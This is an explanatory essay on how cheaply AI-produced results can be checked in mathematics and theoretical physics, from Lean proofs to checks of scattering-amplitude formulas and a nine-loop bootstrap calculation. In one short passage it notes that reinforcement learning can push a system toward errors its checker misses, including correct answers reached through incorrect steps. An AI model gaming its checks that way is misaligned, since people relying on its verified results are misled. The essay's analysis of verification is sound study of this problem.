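# Does theoretical physics offer cheap verification for AI discovery?

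## What is cheap verification, and why is mathematics expected to come first?

Verification is cheap when checking whether a proposed result is right takes far less time, money and expert attention than finding it did. This matters to AI forecasters because AI systems can produce thousands of candidate results, which are worth little until someone has sorted the right ones from the wrong. Many forecasters have expected AI to make its first major discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nobody needs a laboratory. Theoretical physics is an obvious field to consider next, because theoretical physicists also work with equations and can run many tests without measuring anything. But they are trying to describe nature, and a set of equations can be free of error and still not describe it correctly.

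### What makes a check cheap

Factoring is the standard example. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a smaller case at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. The audience needed less than an hour to be sure of the factors, while Cole later said that finding them had taken him three years of Sundays.

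A check can be cheap in some ways and not in others. It may need money for computers, equipment and salaries. It may also take a long time, and more money can't speed up some tests. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a population. Checks may also need expert attention, which can be scarcer than money or time. Physics World has reported a shortage of suitable people in mathematics now that AI systems produce proofs at scale.

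The remaining two parts, the rate of false passes and coverage, determine how much a pass establishes. The rate of false passes is how often a wrong result gets through, and coverage is how much of the claim the check tests. Cole's multiplication has a very low rate of false passes, since only an arithmetic error could let a wrong pair of factors through. It fully covers the claim that these two numbers multiply to 2⁶⁷ − 1, but not the further claim that both factors are prime, which needs a separate test.

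Schoolchildren once learned a much quicker test of a multiplication, called casting out nines. They added up the digits of each factor and of the answer, repeating until each was a single digit, and then checked the multiplication using those digits instead of the full numbers. Both of Cole's factors reduce to 1, and so does 2⁶⁷ − 1, so the answer passes because 1 × 1 = 1. Every correct product must pass, because adding up digits preserves the remainder on division by nine. But a correct answer copied down with two digits swapped has the same digit sum, so it also passes, as do about one in nine wrong answers picked at random.

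Casting out nines is a necessary check, meaning that every correct answer passes it, but some wrong answers do too. Multiplying the factors out in full is a decisive check, meaning that only a correct answer passes. A decisive check shows only that an answer solves the problem as stated, which may not be the problem people wanted to solve.

### The mathematics-first view

The argument behind the forecast applies to any field. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can earn a graded score instead of only a pass or fail. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within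 a few years. Mathematics has most of them. It lacks the graded score, because a proof is either valid or not, but a developer can get a usable substitute by averaging passes and failures over many examples.

A checker can make an unreliable source of ideas useful by filtering a large number of machine attempts. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced several mathematical innovations, as a clever form of guess-and-check. A typical task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Most guesses fail, but this hardly matters because a bad guess takes little effort to check and discard.

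How well the filter works depends heavily on the false-pass rate. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that the check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. A thousand attempts then yield about one right result and ten wrong ones. The check can't tell these eleven apart, so an expert has to go through them by hand. If the check instead passes one wrong answer in a million, almost everything that passes is right. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the false-pass rate, the share of passing results that are right is p / (p + (1 − p)f). The rarer the right answers, the smaller f has to be to keep that share high. Combining necessary checks helps. Two checks that each miss one error in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand, provided that errors missed by the first are no more likely than others to be missed by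 the second.

The same checker can also supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system's attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic checker can produce millions of scores without a human grader. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained on a million informally worded problems that its developers had turned into formal ones, and which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training also makes false passes more dangerous than the arithmetic above suggests, because a system rewarded for passing will drift towards whatever passes, including errors the checker misses. Cornelio and colleagues also point out that when only the final answer is checked, a model can learn to reach correct answers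 through incorrect steps.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats the rapid progress in mathematics, a "wholly verifiable domain", as a preview of what AI will do to research on AI itself. Companies have had a related reason to pursue mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that firms see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as a key to general intelligence. Cornelio and colleagues give a reason to expect the sciences to come later. The sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which a computer could check everything, so the method that trained AlphaProof does not carry over to them in general.

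Checkability probably does not fully explain where AI has succeeded in mathematics. Progress has leaned towards the areas where checking helps most. Patel mentions the search for counterexamples, as opposed to the invention of theories, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. But Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester who tracks AI solutions to a well-known collection of problems, told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Proofs in category theory are in principle as open to machine checking as any others, so something besides the difficulty of checking must have held AI back there.

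### Proof assistants and the record of 2026

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software called a proof assistant does the checking. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. Mathematicians favour Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can build on. Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand, which took a lot of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work.

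AI systems now write formal proofs, and they also find new ones. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. By Hales's account, the project generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. It checked an argument that dates from the 1990s, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that it completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. Four days later OpenAI announced a new result, with a Lean proof, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician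 at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

The Riemann proof shows how much work a very good check takes. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Few experts would have volunteered to read that much, since alleged proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and none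 of them needed to follow the argument. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the somewhat shorter Fermat proof, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), but that much computing is still trivial compared with 20 years of human work.

Proof checkers sometimes accept false proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a repost of the developers' account, they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The September release notes (Lean, 2026) list three more such flaws, which adversarial testing with AI had found. The volunteers therefore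 ran several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof. Two of these checkers have a formally proved guarantee against letting false proofs through, which takes set theory for granted.

Coverage is the harder problem, since Lean verifies the statement it is given, which may differ from the theorem people have in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is therefore a counterexample. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it. Within those limits, a Lean proof is the closest thing any science has to a decisive check. Mathematicians still have to understand why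 the theorem is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities said at the end of their statement on the Riemann proof that they look forward to work that will help explain its new ideas.

### What there is to check in physics

Physicists distinguish between theories, models and predictions, terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A theory is a set of general rules, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity. A model applies those rules to a particular situation with simplifications, such as treating the Sun and planets as points with given masses. A prediction is a number or pattern that follows from the theory and model together and that someone could compare with a measurement, such as the slow rate at which the oval of Mercury's orbit turns.

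Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's laws to predict how fast Mercury's orbit turns. The orbit turns faster than predicted by about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. The derivation was correct, and Newton's laws do not contradict one another. Some astronomers thought the model was missing a planet near the Sun and looked for it. The fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the difference without an extra planet.

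We can ask three questions of any result in theoretical physics: Does the conclusion follow from the assumptions? Is the theory consistent, so that its rules never contradict each other or give nonsense such as probabilities that add up to more than one? Is it true of nature? Newton's account of Mercury does well on the first two questions but fails the third. A mathematician who has proved a theorem from the standard axioms has usually finished, but a physicist with a flawless derivation may have learned only what would happen in a world with different laws. Proof software can in principle check a derivation in physics once somebody has written down the assumptions formally, but this would show only that the conclusion follows from those assumptions.

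Much of the physics that follows belongs to quantum field theory. A field is a quantity with a value at every point of space and time, like the temperature in a room. In quantum field theory, each kind of particle is an excitation of a field, something like a ripple that comes only in whole units. An electron is a unit of the electron field, and a photon, the particle of light, is a unit of the electromagnetic field. Despite its name, quantum field theory is a framework for writing down many different theories. Physicists specify a theory by choosing its fields, its symmetries and how strongly the fields act on each other. One such theory is the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Physicists also study many theories that nobody thinks describe our world, often because the calculations are easier.

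*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. It says that quantum field theory is unusually well suited to hard calculations with checkable answers. It also says that these calculations come late in research, because there is no answer to check until physicists have constructed a theory, found the right questions to ask of it, and turned those questions into something they can calculate.

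## How can a formula for particle scattering be checked without an experiment?

When particles collide, quantum theory gives only a probability for each possible outcome. Physicists calculate that probability by squaring the size of a complex number called a scattering amplitude. A formula for an amplitude gives this number in terms of the momenta of all the incoming and outgoing particles. Testing a formula by experiment takes a particle collider and a great many collisions, but physicists can catch most mistakes without an experiment.

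Many of the best-studied amplitudes are for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force and so hold quarks together inside protons. A gluon has no mass, and its spin points either along its direction of travel (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). Each combination of gluon helicities in a collision has its own amplitude.

Physicists can rarely compute an amplitude exactly, so they approximate it with Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way for the particles to merge and split, and stands for one algebraic term. Diagrams without closed loops branch like trees. Their sum, called the tree-level amplitude, is usually the largest part of the full amplitude. Including diagrams with more loops makes the result more precise but much harder to compute.

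### Thousands of diagrams and a one-line answer

Even at tree level, the number of diagrams grows quickly. Four gluons need 4 diagrams, five need 25, six need 220 and seven need 2,485. Most of the terms cancel. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed that when exactly two gluons have negative helicity, the sum simplifies to a single fraction for any number of gluons.

Reading the fraction takes some notation. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two pairs of numbers called spinors. From the spinors of two particles, i and j, physicists form two products, written ⟨ij⟩ and [ij], which change sign when i and j swap places. For real particles both products have size √(2EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θ)), where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the energies and θ is the angle between the directions of travel. Both therefore go to zero when the two particles fly the same way, or when either one loses all its energy.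 If r and s are the gluons with negative helicity, the Parke–Taylor formula, leaving out constants, is

Aₙ = ⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩)

The gluons appear in the denominator in a fixed cyclic order. Gluons carry a kind of charge called colour, and physicists use it to split the full amplitude into pieces that each correspond to one such order.

A computer can evaluate this fraction almost instantly. Parke and Taylor conjectured it, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later with a method that physicists now also use as a standard check.

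### Checks at a desk

The Berends–Giele recursion calculates the field produced by a group of neighbouring gluons from the fields of the smaller groups inside it. A program calculates each group's field once and reuses it, so it doesn't have to list thousands of diagrams that share the same parts. To test a proposed formula, a physicist picks random momenta that conserve energy and momentum, puts them into both the formula and the recursion, and compares the two results to many digits.

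False passes are very rare because randomly chosen momenta are almost never the special ones at which two different fractions of this kind agree. But the comparison covers only the number of gluons and the helicities that the physicist tried, and it relies on the reference program being correct.

Gauge invariance gives another test. A polarisation vector represents each gluon's helicity and contains an arbitrary reference direction with no physical meaning. Changing this direction changes the values of individual diagrams but must not change their sum. A physicist can therefore repeat the calculation with a different reference direction, and if the totals differ, a diagram is probably missing or has the wrong sign.

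Gluons are also identical particles, so swapping all the labels of two gluons cannot change the full amplitude. The resulting rules for a single ordering include that reversing the order must multiply the amplitude by (−1)ⁿ. The Parke–Taylor formula is easily seen to satisfy this rule, because reversal flips the sign of each of the n brackets in the denominator. Another rule is that if one gluon moves through every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes must add up to zero.

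The soft limit takes a little more algebra. A theorem that goes back to Steven Weinberg fixes what happens as one particle's energy falls to zero: the amplitude must turn into the amplitude without that particle, multiplied by a known "soft factor". Suppose gluon n has positive helicity and its energy E goes to zero. Only two brackets in the Parke–Taylor formula contain n, namely ⟨n−1, n⟩ and ⟨n1⟩. The formula for n − 1 gluons has the same numerator and shares all the other brackets, but it closes the circle with ⟨n−1, 1⟩. Dividing one formula by the other gives

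Aₙ = [⟨n−1, 1⟩ / (⟨n−1, n⟩⟨n1⟩)] × Aₙ₋₁

The expression in square brackets is the soft factor that the theorem requires. Both brackets in its denominator shrink like √E, so it grows like 1/E. This growth reflects how easily colliding particles give off low-energy gluons. Once gluon n carries no momentum, the remaining gluons conserve momentum among themselves, so Aₙ₋₁ is a proper amplitude. This short calculation covers every n.

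A correct formula must pass the soft-limit test, but a wrong one can pass it too. Suppose Parke and Taylor had put a stray factor of 2 in front of their formula. Both sides of the soft-limit equation would double, so the formula would still pass. It would also pass the tests of gauge invariance and reordering, but it would fail a test called factorisation. At certain momenta, a particle in the middle of the process can travel freely before it interacts again. The amplitude must then break into a product of two smaller amplitudes, one for making that particle and one for what happens to it next. The stray factor would double the full amplitude but quadruple the product, because each smaller amplitude would carry its own factor of 2.

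The recursion can provide a stronger check than any of these tests because it completely determines the amplitude. If a formula is right for the smallest case, and algebra shows that it satisfies the recursion for general n, then it is right for every n. This is a proof, though somebody has to be sure of the algebra. Comparing numerical values for up to 20 gluons is much less work, but the formula could still fail at 21.

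### An exception to a textbook zero

Textbooks state that the tree amplitude is zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues found an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026). Four physicists and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote the paper, and two AI models did part of the mathematics.

The textbook argument relies on counting. Each term in the amplitude must pair every polarisation vector with either another polarisation vector or a momentum. If the spinor of the negative-helicity gluon is used as the reference spinor for all the other gluons, every pairing of two polarisation vectors gives zero. A nonzero term would then need n momenta, one for each polarisation vector, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2, so every term is zero.

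This choice of reference puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of the polarisation vector for each other gluon a. If ⟨1a⟩ is zero, this means dividing by zero, and the argument fails. Guevara and colleagues show that the amplitude can be nonzero only if ⟨ij⟩ is zero for every pair of gluons while the products [ij] are not, a condition they call half-collinear. Real gluons cannot meet this condition, because in ordinary spacetime ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] are always zero together. The condition can be met in Klein space, a mathematical variant of spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. No collider could therefore test the result directly, so it can only be checked by calculation.

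The usual numerical check, which uses randomly chosen momenta, would have missed the exception. Random momenta almost never line up in this way, so the check would have returned zero every time and seemed to confirm the textbooks. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues explain in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) that a widely used shortcut, BCFW recursion, misses it too. The shortcut leaves out a tiny imaginary term in the Feynman rules, and the surviving amplitude comes entirely from that term. Many people had used the zero without trouble. In Krys's *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, a former amplitudes researcher recalls relying on it for years, in computer code and by hand.

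### A conjecture, a 12-hour proof and a week of checking

The physicists found the exception themselves. They adapted the Berends–Giele recursion to the half-collinear case and worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. Apart from factors that enforce the alignment, each answer depends only on whether certain brackets are positive or negative. The answer for three gluons is a single sign, but the one for six has 32 terms, and they could not find a simpler form. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, they had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT the previous spring, but it "just fumbled," as Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, put it.

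GPT-5.2 Pro did better. It simplified the expressions in the case where one gluon comes in and all the others go out, and each one became a short product. From these it guessed a formula for any number of gluons:

Aₙ = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½(sgn[m, m+1] + sgn[1, 2+⋯+m])

Here sgn is +1 for a positive bracket and −1 for a negative one, and "2+⋯+m" means the sum of the spinors of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is +1, 0 or −1, so the product is too.

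The formula passes the soft test almost as easily as Parke and Taylor's does. Conservation of momentum makes [1, 2+⋯+(n−1)] equal to [n, 1], so the last factor is ½(sgn[n−1, n] + sgn[n, 1]), which is the soft factor for half-collinear gluons. As gluon n loses its energy, the other factors become the formula for n − 1 gluons.

An internal OpenAI system produced a proof. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes the system as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, meaning a model running inside software that organises its work. It spent about 12 hours on the problem, and it found the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from the physicists' recursion, which adds up every way of cutting the list of gluons into consecutive groups. When all the outgoing gluons have positive energy, any group of two or more contributes nothing. Only one term remains, and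 rewriting it in terms of signs gives the formula. OpenAI calls this a formal proof, but the paper presents it as ordinary mathematics for people to read, with no code for a proof assistant.

The physicists then checked the formula by hand against the recursion and confirmed that it obeys the soft theorem and the rules for reordering gluons. The Harvard Gazette reports that they spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it and writing the paper. That was far less time than the months they had been stuck, though much longer than the 12 hours of computing. A computer could have tested the formula for six or ten gluons with hardly any human effort, but checking the general case required specialists to follow an argument, which took part of the week.

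Other physicists have since reached parts of the result by different methods. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude from a calculation in curved space, and *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches several examples using a different gauge. Miller's long review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), still goes through the standard proof that these amplitudes vanish, but adds a footnote about the exception.

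### The same result for gravity

The physicists next turned to the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. Krys quotes the prompts they gave GPT-5.2 Pro on 17 February, five days after the gluon paper appeared. They pasted in the paper, asked the model to generalise it to gravity, added two cautions about differences between the theories, and then mostly told it to carry on. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 4 March.

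The five-graviton amplitude generally has 44 terms when written out in full, but in one region of momenta it reduces to ([21] + [31] + [41])([32] + [42])[43]. For n gravitons, the amplitude in this region is a product of n − 2 such factors. The paper derives this product in two ways. The first derivation builds it up from three gravitons using an infinite family of symmetries of gravity, and assumes that the symmetries apply here and that the amplitude varies smoothly within the region. The second uses a Berends–Giele recursion and needs neither assumption. It gives the same product, which also supports the assumptions made in the first.

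In August three of the five authors, joined by Juan Maldacena, found the product a third way. *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quantum theory of large matrices that many physicists believe is equivalent to a theory of gravity in eleven dimensions. They relate the amplitude to a count of certain stable states, and for the simplest region the count matches the earlier formula exactly. They have not yet compared the two in all the other regions. Such a different calculation would be very unlikely to repeat a mistake in the earlier algebra. The match also supports the conjecture that the matrix theory is equivalent to gravity.

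OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) says that much of the time between the two papers was spent confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, more than was spent coming up with the ideas. Physicists had long been used to spending more time on the ideas. The model had made the earlier steps so fast that the expert's share of the checking now took up most of the schedule, even though the checks were no slower than before.

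### How much the models contributed

The critics question how important the result is and who deserves the credit, which desk checks can't settle. They have not said that the formulas are wrong. Alexandru Lupsasca, an author of both papers who works at OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that the gluon result was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was more modest about the physics, which he expected to interest specialists in one subfield.

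4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026) gives a much cooler assessment. The blogger, who helped mentor Guevara when Guevara was a master's student, compares the internal model's 12-hour run to what an unusually bright student might contribute in several months. In the blogger's view, most students could have simplified the expressions with standard algebra software, perhaps after a couple of weeks, and it was easy to guess the general formula from the simplified cases. The proof starts with an idea from an old technique that none of the paper's authors regularly use. Finding it would show initiative in a student, but is less impressive for a language model trained on papers from across the field. The blogger's main complaint is that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or outputs for the gluon paper, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the models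 had.

Krys, who has a PhD in this area, was more impressed. Krys thought the simplification needed real skill, because algebra software is of little use to someone who does not know which steps to apply and in what order, and put the chance of finding the proof without strong assistance at under 5%. Without the prompts for the gluon paper, it is hard to say which of the two is closer to the truth about it. The graviton prompts, which OpenAI did release, favour Krys's view because they contain so little guidance. OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with a "beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, but one of the prompts includes an instruction to use the matrix-tree theorem. It is unclear from the prompts alone who brought it up first.

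People came up with the idea of looking for an exception. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup by one of OpenAI's competitors, traces the idea to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, and describes the model's part as spotting a pattern in complicated expressions. To test whether a model could have had the idea, Krys asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whether the textbook argument has any exceptions. Claude found the right one only after a hint from Krys.

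Some specialists doubt that the exception was very surprising. In a comment on the 4gravitons post, Vasily Sotnikov pointed out that the three-gluon amplitude, which physicists have known about for decades, exists for essentially the same reason. The blogger replied that few people had thought it through, which was enough to justify a paper. Brandhuber and colleagues add that the textbook zero still holds if one treats the amplitude as an ordinary function of complex momenta. They still consider the new amplitudes worth having. Three-gluon amplitudes also require unphysical momenta, and BCFW recursion builds all the other tree amplitudes from them.

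### Letting a numerical check run the search

The check that would have missed the half-collinear exception works very well for ordinary momenta, and it can run without a physicist. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, Gu and Krippendorf (2026) used it to direct an automated search for faster ways to compute tree amplitudes. Speed matters because the software that simulates collisions evaluates these amplitudes in enormous numbers. One of the collider's experiments is projected to need about 79 billion simulated events a year in its next run.

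An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that calculates amplitudes. A separate evaluator, which the agent could not alter, compared each new version's answers with those of a trusted program. In the search for faster gluon calculations, the trusted program used Berends–Giele recursion, and Gu and Krippendorf had tested it against the Parke–Taylor formula. The evaluator normally rejected any answer that was off by more than one part in a million, with more leeway for large numbers of gluons. A single wrong value earned a score of zero, however fast the program was. The evaluator scored the versions that passed on speed and on how slowly their running time grew with the number of gluons, and the agent used the better ones as starting points.

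The best program ran about 805 times as fast as the original, on average. A second search looked for formulas with less cancellation between large terms, because such cancellation can reduce a computer's precision. A third covered 20 collision processes and cut the arithmetic from 195 million operations to 4 million. Together the three searches produced 115 candidates, took about 8 hours of the agent's time and cost the equivalent of $112. All but one passed the correctness tests, largely because the agent tested and repaired its drafts before submitting them.

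This closely resembles the guess-and-check method that has worked so well in mathematics. No physicist had to read the 115 programs to find out which gave the right numbers. But Gu and Krippendorf had to choose what to search for and supply the trusted programs. Also, the fastest gluon program was a clever reorganisation of a formula physicists already knew.

The researchers also had to check more than the scores. The best program's running time hardly seemed to grow over the range of gluon numbers tested, because fixed overheads hid the increase. They timed it on up to 256 gluons, found that the time rose in proportion to the number of gluons, and read the source code to work out why. The time rises this way only when all the negative-helicity gluons are next to each other. For other arrangements, the program uses slower methods.

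## When do consistency conditions fix the answer?

Physicists can use symmetries, limits and recursions to test a formula they already have. They can also use them to find one, by writing down every formula that could be right and applying the tests until only one is left. They call this a bootstrap because the answer comes from general requirements, without a direct calculation.

Much of the checking is part of a successful bootstrap, since the surviving formula has already passed the tests. But that formula is right only if the initial candidates included the right one.

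### Replacing integrals with algebra

Each loop in a Feynman diagram adds an integral over the momentum of the particle travelling around it. Beyond two or three loops, these integrals are usually too hard to do. In an amplitude bootstrap, physicists instead guess what kinds of function the integrals could produce, and write the amplitude as a sum of those functions with unknown coefficients, called an ansatz. Every condition on the amplitude then becomes a set of linear equations that a computer can solve for the coefficients.

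Here is an invented example that is small enough to do by hand. Suppose we want a function F(x) that comes from integrating twice, and that the only possible trouble spots are where x or 1 − x is zero. Functions of this kind correspond to combinations of two-letter "words", with x and 1 − x as the letters. There are four possible words:

x⊗x, x⊗(1−x), (1−x)⊗x and (1−x)⊗(1−x)

The list of words with their coefficients is called the function's symbol. For instance, the word x⊗x stands for ½(log x)². The first letter of a word shows where the function can first become singular, and the last letter controls its derivative.

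Now we impose some conditions:

- F is not singular at x = 1. This removes both words that begin with 1 − x.
- F stays finite as x goes to 0. This removes x⊗x, because ½(log x)² becomes infinite there. The only word left stands for a multiple of Li₂(1−x), where Li₂(z) = z + z²/4 + z³/9 + ⋯, and we may still have to add a constant.
- F is 0 at x = 1. The constant must therefore be zero.
- F is π²/6 at x = 0. Since Li₂(1) = π²/6, the multiple must be 1.

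So F(x) = Li₂(1−x), which we found without doing an integral. Suppose a colleague has worked out by another method that the slope of F at x = 1 is −1. Our answer has that slope, and we didn't use the slope to find it, so the agreement is a test of our answer. If the colleague had found −2, no function on our list would have met all the conditions, and we would know that a condition was wrong or that the list was too short.

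The symbol makes these calculations manageable by turning complicated identities between functions into simple algebra. But it omits constants like π², so Li₂(1−x) and Li₂(1−x) + π²/6 have the same symbol. A correct symbol therefore gives most of the answer, and physicists have to use further conditions to recover the rest.

### A theory that suits the method

Most of the big successes have come in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory. Yang–Mills theories include the theory of gluons. This one also has supersymmetry, which relates particles of different spin, and it has as much supersymmetry as a theory without gravity can have. "Planar" means that physicists take the number of colours to be infinite, so that only diagrams they can draw on a flat sheet without crossing lines matter. The theory does not describe our world, but it is closely related to the theory of the strong force, and physicists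 use it to develop methods.

The extra symmetry makes the amplitudes much simpler. The first interesting case has six particles, and apart from factors that physicists already know, the amplitude depends on only three ratios built from the momenta. At L loops, its symbol has words of 2L letters, drawn from an alphabet of nine. A nine-loop word has 18 letters, so there are 9¹⁸, or about 150 quadrillion, possible words. Most never appear. For example, only three of the letters can begin a word, and rules limit which letters can follow which.

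Known limits remove many of the remaining candidates. 4gravitons (2016), in *hexagon functions iv steinmann harder*, gives the example of two particles that are nearly lined up. Physicists can calculate the amplitude there by a separate method and discard any guess that does not match it. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026), a set of notes on the mathematics of amplitudes, describes the inputs as knowledge of, "or educated guesses for", the types of function, the symmetries and the limits. The guesses are a weak point because nobody has proved that the assumed functions are sufficient at every loop order.

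Physicists used the method to calculate the six-particle amplitude to three loops in 2011 and to eight in 2023. In *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, Dixon and Liu (2023) reached eight loops indirectly, starting from a form factor, a simpler three-particle quantity that resembles the decay of a Higgs boson into three gluons. Reversing the order of the letters in the form factor's symbol and then translating the letters gives the amplitude's symbol. Physicists had discovered this relation, called antipodal duality, by comparing results, and had no derivation that explained it.

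The duality gives the amplitude only on a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional space of momentum ratios. Dixon and Liu found very few ambiguities when they extended the answer to the rest of the space. They then tested it in five kinds of limit, including those with nearly parallel particles and very high energies, and it passed. This also supported the duality at eight loops.

### Nine loops

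Matt von Hippel worked on the five-, six- and seven-loop calculations before he became a science writer. He writes the 4gravitons blog, where he compared the gluon proof to the work of a bright student. In an August 2026 post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he wrote that AI's results on amplitudes had so far been at student level, and that he would start to worry when it solved one of the field's big outstanding problems. One of his examples was calculating the six-particle amplitude at nine loops on a budget that an ordinary academic could afford.

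In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, von Hippel (2026) says he chose a calculation because progress in mathematics depends on new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. He wanted a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to need too much computing.

By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic had told him that it was done. They had used Claude Fable 5.1, a model anyone could pay to use, in Claude Science, a system that lets the model write and run programs for days. A report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), describes their instructions. They asked for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills at nine loops. They then told Claude that they were going to bed and that it should continue until they told it to stop, reporting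 every four to six hours.

Claude did the calculation in two ways. One was a direct bootstrap of the amplitude, written in Python with a free algebra library. The computing took about a week on 96 processor cores and cost about $100.

The other method went through the form factor, as Dixon and Liu's had. Claude turned the problem into a set of linear equations and solved them in whole numbers, so there were no rounding errors. The usual approach would have had 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in the computer's memory. Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer and symmetry to shrink the problem further, which left 76,000 unknowns. The conditions then fixed all of them. Translated back into an amplitude, the result had more than 30 billion terms on a single slice of the space of momenta, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

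The two methods agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients that could be compared, according to 张 (2026), *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, in China's Science and Technology Daily. Claude's programs also reproduced the known eight-loop result. Antipov (2026), in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, reports that a thousand randomly chosen coefficients matched the published ones exactly. Each method would have cost an ordinary customer $1,000 to $2,000, nearly all of it for running the language model.

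Anthropic then sent the result to Lance Dixon, who had held the eight-loop record and whose group had been stuck on nine loops. He received it on 1 September and, after two weeks of checking, confirmed that it was right. Claude had used methods that he and his collaborators had developed, and it gave its answer in their file format. Dixon remarked that Claude was also checking his group's past work in the process.

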